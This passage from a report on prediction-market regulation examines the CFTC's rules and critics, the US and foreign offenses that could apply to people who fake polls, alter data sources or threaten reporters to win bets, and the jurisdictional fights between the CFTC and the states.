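Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the June proposal "hands-off". It objected that the agency had narrowed the list of sensitive activities instead of adding elections and geopolitical events. Adding elections would have addressed false polls more directly, since a forger can't profit from a contract that no exchange lists. But it would also have ended election trading on the registered exchanges, where the CFTC can see the trades, and left the offshore market open to anyone with a VPN.

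Other critics question how the CFTC weighs the public interest. DeFi Rate's *CFTC’s Prediction Markets Rule Draws Scrutiny Over Public Interest Gaps* reports the complaint that in its proposal the agency judged sports contracts mainly on market integrity, but judged war, assassination and injury contracts on wider harms as well. Peter Sanchez Guarda, a lawyer who spent 22 years at the CFTC, expected opponents to argue in court that the agency had not justified its approach. Rybaltowski's *Prediction market roundup* (2026) reports that the NFL criticized the agency's plans for protecting the integrity of sports.

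Selig says the final rule gives the agency a "durable, transparent framework" with known factors and deadlines. That is a fair point in the industry's favor, because an exchange has little reason to invest in policing a contract if it can't tell in advance whether the contract is legal. The rule also counts surveillance and contacts with sports leagues in a contract's favor, which rewards exchanges that spend money on them. Its weakness is that it mostly decides which subjects people may bet on, and a contract on an acceptable subject can still rely on a poor source, as the daily weather contracts showed.

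Some members of Congress want to take away the agency's discretion over contracts on war and death. The DEATH BETS Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in March 2026, would bar registered exchanges from listing contracts on war, terrorism, assassination or a person's death. The BETS OFF Act, from Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Greg Casar, also targets contracts on events whose outcome somebody knows or controls. It would cover the contract on Santos's attendance, but if read strictly, it could also ban contracts on official inflation figures, which a few statisticians know before everyone else. A ban that binds only registered exchanges would not have applied to the offshore contracts on Myrnohrad or Beit Shemesh.

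### Four people and the offenses that fit them

How the law treats a fake depends on who made it and what they did next. The table applies US law to four people in the United States.

| Person | Offense that fits best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes a poll and trades on it | commodities fraud, price manipulation, wire fraud | connecting the trader to the poll |
| Fakes a poll and does not trade | possibly a false market report; fraud if the poll raises money | free speech |
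| Alters a source to win a bet | wire fraud, plus bribery or computer crime | proving the bet and the intent |
| Threatens a reporter to win a bet | interstate threats or extortion | identifying the sender |

It is ordinary fraud to invent a poll, buy the candidate's contracts and sell them to people who believe the poll, and free speech is no defense. The false poll is a misleading statement in connection with a swap, and the purchase shows the person's motive. Santos's case is similar, because the CFTC found that he held contracts on his own attendance while posting about it. Federal prosecutors could also charge wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

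The case is much weaker if the person who faked the event did not trade on it. Rule 180.1 requires only a connection with a swap, so the CFTC might argue that a fake election poll meets that requirement if the race has open contracts. It might also argue that the poll is a false report on market conditions. Either argument would be a new use of the law, since Akin describes the Santos settlement as the agency's first case of manipulation on a prediction market.

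The First Amendment would be the larger obstacle. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most justices rejected the idea that a statement loses protection merely because it is false. They left room to punish lies told for money or other material gain. In 2014 and 2016, federal appeals courts struck down Minnesota's and Ohio's laws against false statements in campaigns. Someone like Rahil Prakash, who invented polls to see whether they would spread and had no known bets, would have a strong defense, but a campaign that knowingly used a fake poll to collect donations would not.

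The charge for altering a source depends on how it was done. Paying a city clerk to mark the Harrow Bridge as closed is bribery, and breaking into the city's website is a computer crime. An employee who uses their own login is harder to charge with hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorized access merely by using it for a bad purpose. If the person who changed the Myrnohrad map had permission to edit it, prosecutors would probably need evidence of a bet, or of payment from a bettor, to prove fraud rather than just a breach of the institute's rules.

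Threatening a reporter is a crime whether or not a bet is involved. Sending a threat across state or national borders to injure someone carries up to five years in prison, and up to 20 if the sender is trying to extort money or something else of value. Whether a corrected article counts as a thing of value is debatable, though the bettor who threatened Fabian claimed it would save him $900,000. The First Amendment doesn't protect genuine threats, but since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) prosecutors have to show that the speaker at least recklessly disregarded the risk that the words would seem threatening. Messages that describe a reporter's family and set a 90-minute deadline would easily meet that test, while a rude email asking for a correction would not.

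The forged screenshot in which Fabian seemed to admit a mistake could support a fraud charge against a trader who used it to mislead other bettors. The threats fit the commodities laws badly because they deceived nobody.

### What an offshore trader escapes

An American who uses a VPN to reach the offshore Polymarket from the United States is still subject to US law. The Act's provisions on swaps cover a foreigner's conduct abroad only if it has a direct and significant connection with US commerce. Prosecutors may still be able to charge the foreigner with wire fraud if the scheme used American communications, but they would need the suspect's own country to cooperate.

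Anonymity helps both people who fake events and people who expose them. The November 23 rule does not give the CFTC identity records from exchanges it does not supervise, and those exchanges have no federal duty to monitor trading or protect settlement. Investigators can follow the money on the public blockchain, which may lead to a name if the trader cashes out through a company that checks customers' identities, though a careful trader can make this harder.

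If anonymity cuts the chance of getting caught to 1%, even a $1 million penalty would not deter a trader who could make $21,398, as in the Paris case, because the expected loss is only about $10,200. Raising the maximum penalty tenfold would change that, but only for people a court could find and make pay.

The four offenses also differ in how much enforcement depends on the exchange. Local police can investigate a heated thermometer, a bribed clerk or a threat wherever the bet takes place, because they can examine the thermometer or question the clerk or victim. A false poll that moves a price on an offshore exchange leaves only losing traders, many of whom may themselves be anonymous.

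### Why the fight with the states matters

The Ninth Circuit ruled against Kalshi twice in 2026. It held that the company's sports contracts are sports wagers, not swaps, which cleared the way for Nevada to enforce its gambling laws. In September it sided with two Native American tribes over bets placed on their land. It sent the question of election contracts back to a lower court, according to Sieroty.

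These rulings could affect who can punish a manipulator, because the CFTC's fraud powers depend heavily on a contract being a swap or a future. If sports contracts are only wagers, someone who rigs one in Nevada may be outside Rule 180.1, although wire fraud law and the federal ban on bribery in sports would still apply. State regulators, who have long experience excluding cheats from sportsbooks, would take over much of the enforcement. If courts extended the same reasoning to elections, the CFTC could lose its clearest legal basis for acting against someone who faked a poll of a California race and traded on it.

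Havemann argues that the final rule makes the Nevada ruling moot, because the judges relied heavily on the old Rule 40.11 and said their reading would hold until the agency amended it. That argument covers only part of the ruling, because the judges also found that sports contracts aren't swaps, and amending Rule 40.11 does not by itself change the definition of a swap.

The CFTC is seeking "exclusive jurisdiction" over prediction markets, beyond the reach of the states, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. In October it published a rule that takes licensed sportsbooks out of the swap definition and a proposal to add event contracts to it (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). By June the agency was already suing six states (Front Office Sports, 2026), and in July New York sought $36 billion from Kalshi.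 States, the NFL and others have urged the Supreme Court to take up the question (ReadWrite, 2026, *Event Contracts*).

The answer affects a large share of American sports betting. An analyst at Macquarie, quoted by Sieroty, estimated that people traded $18.8 billion in sports contracts in November 2026, slightly more than the $18.1 billion wagered at online sportsbooks, though the two figures may count bets differently. Until the courts decide, a league that suspects a fixed game may have to report it to a federal agency, a state regulator or both.

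### France, Britain and Singapore

France blocked Polymarket's website under its gambling law, but the suspected tampering at the Paris airport is a separate criminal matter. Interfering with the operation of an automated data system in France carries up to five years in prison and a fine of €150,000. Prosecutors do not have to show that the accused placed a bet, that the bet was legal or that the contract was a derivative.

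Singapore also blocked Polymarket, in January 2025, and its law punishes customers as well as operators. Betting with an unlicensed service can bring a fine of up to S$10,000 and six months in jail. These penalties reduce the number of people who might be tempted to rig an outcome, but they may also discourage losing bettors from reporting fraud, since they would have to admit that they bet illegally.

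Britain's offense of cheating at gambling fits manipulation more closely. Under section 42 of the Gambling Act 2005, cheating can include deceiving people about an event on which others have bet, or interfering with that event. The cheat does not have to win, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. In April 2025, Britain's Gambling Commission charged 15 people under this section over bets on the date of the 2024 general election. The same law could apply to somebody who altered a map or heated a thermometer to win a bet, whether or not the contract was a swap. Investigators would still have to find out who had placed the bet.
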